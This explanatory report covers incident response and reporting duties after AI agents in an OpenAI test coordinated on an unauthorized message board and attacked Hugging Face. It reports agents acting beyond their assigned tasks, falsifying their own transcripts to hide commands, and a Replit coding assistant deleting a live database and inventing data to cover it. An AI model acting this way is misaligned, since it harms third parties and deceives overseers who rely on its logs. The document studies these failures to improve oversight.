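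OpenAI gives a specific explanation for its date, which is that the credentials matched. The date also fits Hugging Face's statement, in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, that it learned of OpenAI's role only that week. But that statement can't rule out that somebody at OpenAI suspected the connection earlier.

An outside investigation doesn't settle this question either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, although agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. The evidence also supported Hugging Face's report that it had cut off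 access on July 13. But the investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13, and its terms excluded OpenAI's response, so information about the later contacts comes from the companies' accounts.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded its use of software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff responding to a serious alert like the one on June 27 would need a good reason to let the test continue.

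OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitoring would raise.

The changes also focus on what OpenAI can detect itself. Its plan for escalating warnings mentions automated monitoring and employees, but not complaints from outsiders. If an agent slows down another company's service and its own records show nothing suspicious, a complaint from that company may be the only warning.

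### Shared records and joint response plans

Organizations that share a platform can agree in advance how to exchange evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organization keep a signed record of what its own agents do, in a form that the others can combine with theirs. The signature prevents an organization from quietly changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that a recorded action happened. They also recommend that participants report incidents to one another and plan a joint response to data leaks before any occur.

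A similar plan could cover slowdowns. The database company's contract could require each customer to name a technical contact who must answer messages about its agents within an hour, and could let the company temporarily limit an agent if nobody answers. This would have a fair chance of working because all the customers sign the same contract, whereas no organization can impose these rules on every agent on the open internet.

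Records from the harmed party are useful even when the agent operator keeps detailed logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsifications they found were small tests, but the researchers can't rule out better-hidden ones. With an independent record from the affected system, the operator can check the agent's transcript.

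### Formal investigations

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on August 26, which was 37 days after the companies connected the incidents. Reports like these can explain why agents misbehaved and help other operators avoid the same mistakes, but they come too late to stop the original harm.

Some of the explanation may also be wrong. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work, though the investigators said OpenAI had withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

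Early accounts need corrections. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27, then corrected the length of the attack and its description of some outside software. A harmed organization shouldn't wait for certainty before warning others. It can send what it knows, say what is uncertain and make corrections later.

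### What incident databases record

Public incident databases help researchers study many failures together. The OECD's monitor classifies each event by industry, affected groups, type of harm and the task of the AI system, and links to news articles. An event counts as an incident if the harm has happened and as a hazard if the harm is only possible.

The OECD's PocketOS entry lists economic and reputational harm to businesses and consumers. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes a similar case, in which a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, then invented data to hide the mistake. The summaries and classifications in both entries are AI-generated.

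These fields help a reader find other cases of deleted databases, but not of overloaded connection pools. The entries have no fields for normal latency, latency during the incident, the resource that ran out, how long detection took, or which party noticed first.

Slowdowns also rarely become news, because often nobody connects them to an agent. Near misses leave even less to report, because they cause no damage. The June 27 alert at OpenAI became public only because a much more serious incident followed it.

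### Legal reporting duties

Three sets of rules written for AI require companies to report certain incidents, or commit them to do so.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation |
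| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the code and make the most advanced models, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model against its developer | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

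California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign it. Article 73, the Act's incident-reporting rule for high-risk systems, has little practical effect yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

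None of these rules would require anyone to report the billing slowdown. Cleaning customer records isn't normally a high-risk use, unlike screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The code and SB 53 apply to the company that develops the model, not to a customer that uses it in an agent. Slow invoices would also fall far below the thresholds, and a full day without invoices probably would too.

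Wrongly merging customer records could also create a duty to report under the EU's data protection law. If billing sends the mother's invoice to her daughter, it has disclosed personal data to the wrong person. The responsible company may then have to notify an authority within 72 hours of learning about the mistake, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies whether or not an AI agent made the mistake.

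The Hugging Face attack is a much stronger candidate for reporting. The EU code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so if it covered this test, OpenAI's five-day deadline would have run from July 20 to July 25. It is less clear whether SB 53 requires a report, because the attack caused no known injuries and the law's rule about deception applies only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test wasn't designed to produce it.

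Both deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but the five-day period would have started a week later. An operator that never receives a complaint may never have to report anything. The reports go to authorities, and none of these three rules guarantees a harmed neighbor a warning.

### Whether companies should report more

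If companies also shared reports of less serious incidents, operators could look for the same problem in their own systems before it caused greater harm. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Earlier disclosures might have led OpenAI to take its own warnings more seriously, though that depends on when the other incidents happened and who knew about them.

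If the company with 10,000 agent runs and 109 alarms a day reported every alarm, it would send almost 40,000 reports a year, and only about 8% of them would describe real harm. Reporting only the 270 cases it confirms each month would still occupy almost seven full-time employees if each report took four hours.

The company could instead publish monthly totals, such as 300,000 runs and 270 confirmed cases of harm to neighbors, and list the resource involved and the detection time for each case. It would write a full report only for serious or unusual cases. The totals would include the number of runs, which collections of individual incidents lack. But they would omit harm that nobody noticed, so a company with poor monitoring would appear safer than one that looked carefully.

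Companies also worry that reports will expose customers, trade secrets and weaknesses an attacker could use. Publishing only totals avoids much of this risk, and a detailed report can leave out names. OpenAI, for example, described how its agents misused an account at another company but called that company only "Organization 1". Details such as the date and industry might still identify a small customer, so some reports should go only to other operators or a regulator.

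Voluntary reporting can also make a company that reports honestly look worse than one that stays silent. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions about the report. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposed that the law require independent investigations of incidents above a set severity and give investigators access like that of the agency that investigates American transport accidents.

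That could make serious investigations more independent, but they would still be slow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. The billing company needs somebody to cut the agent's connections that morning, so a named contact who answers within an hour would help it more than any of these reports.
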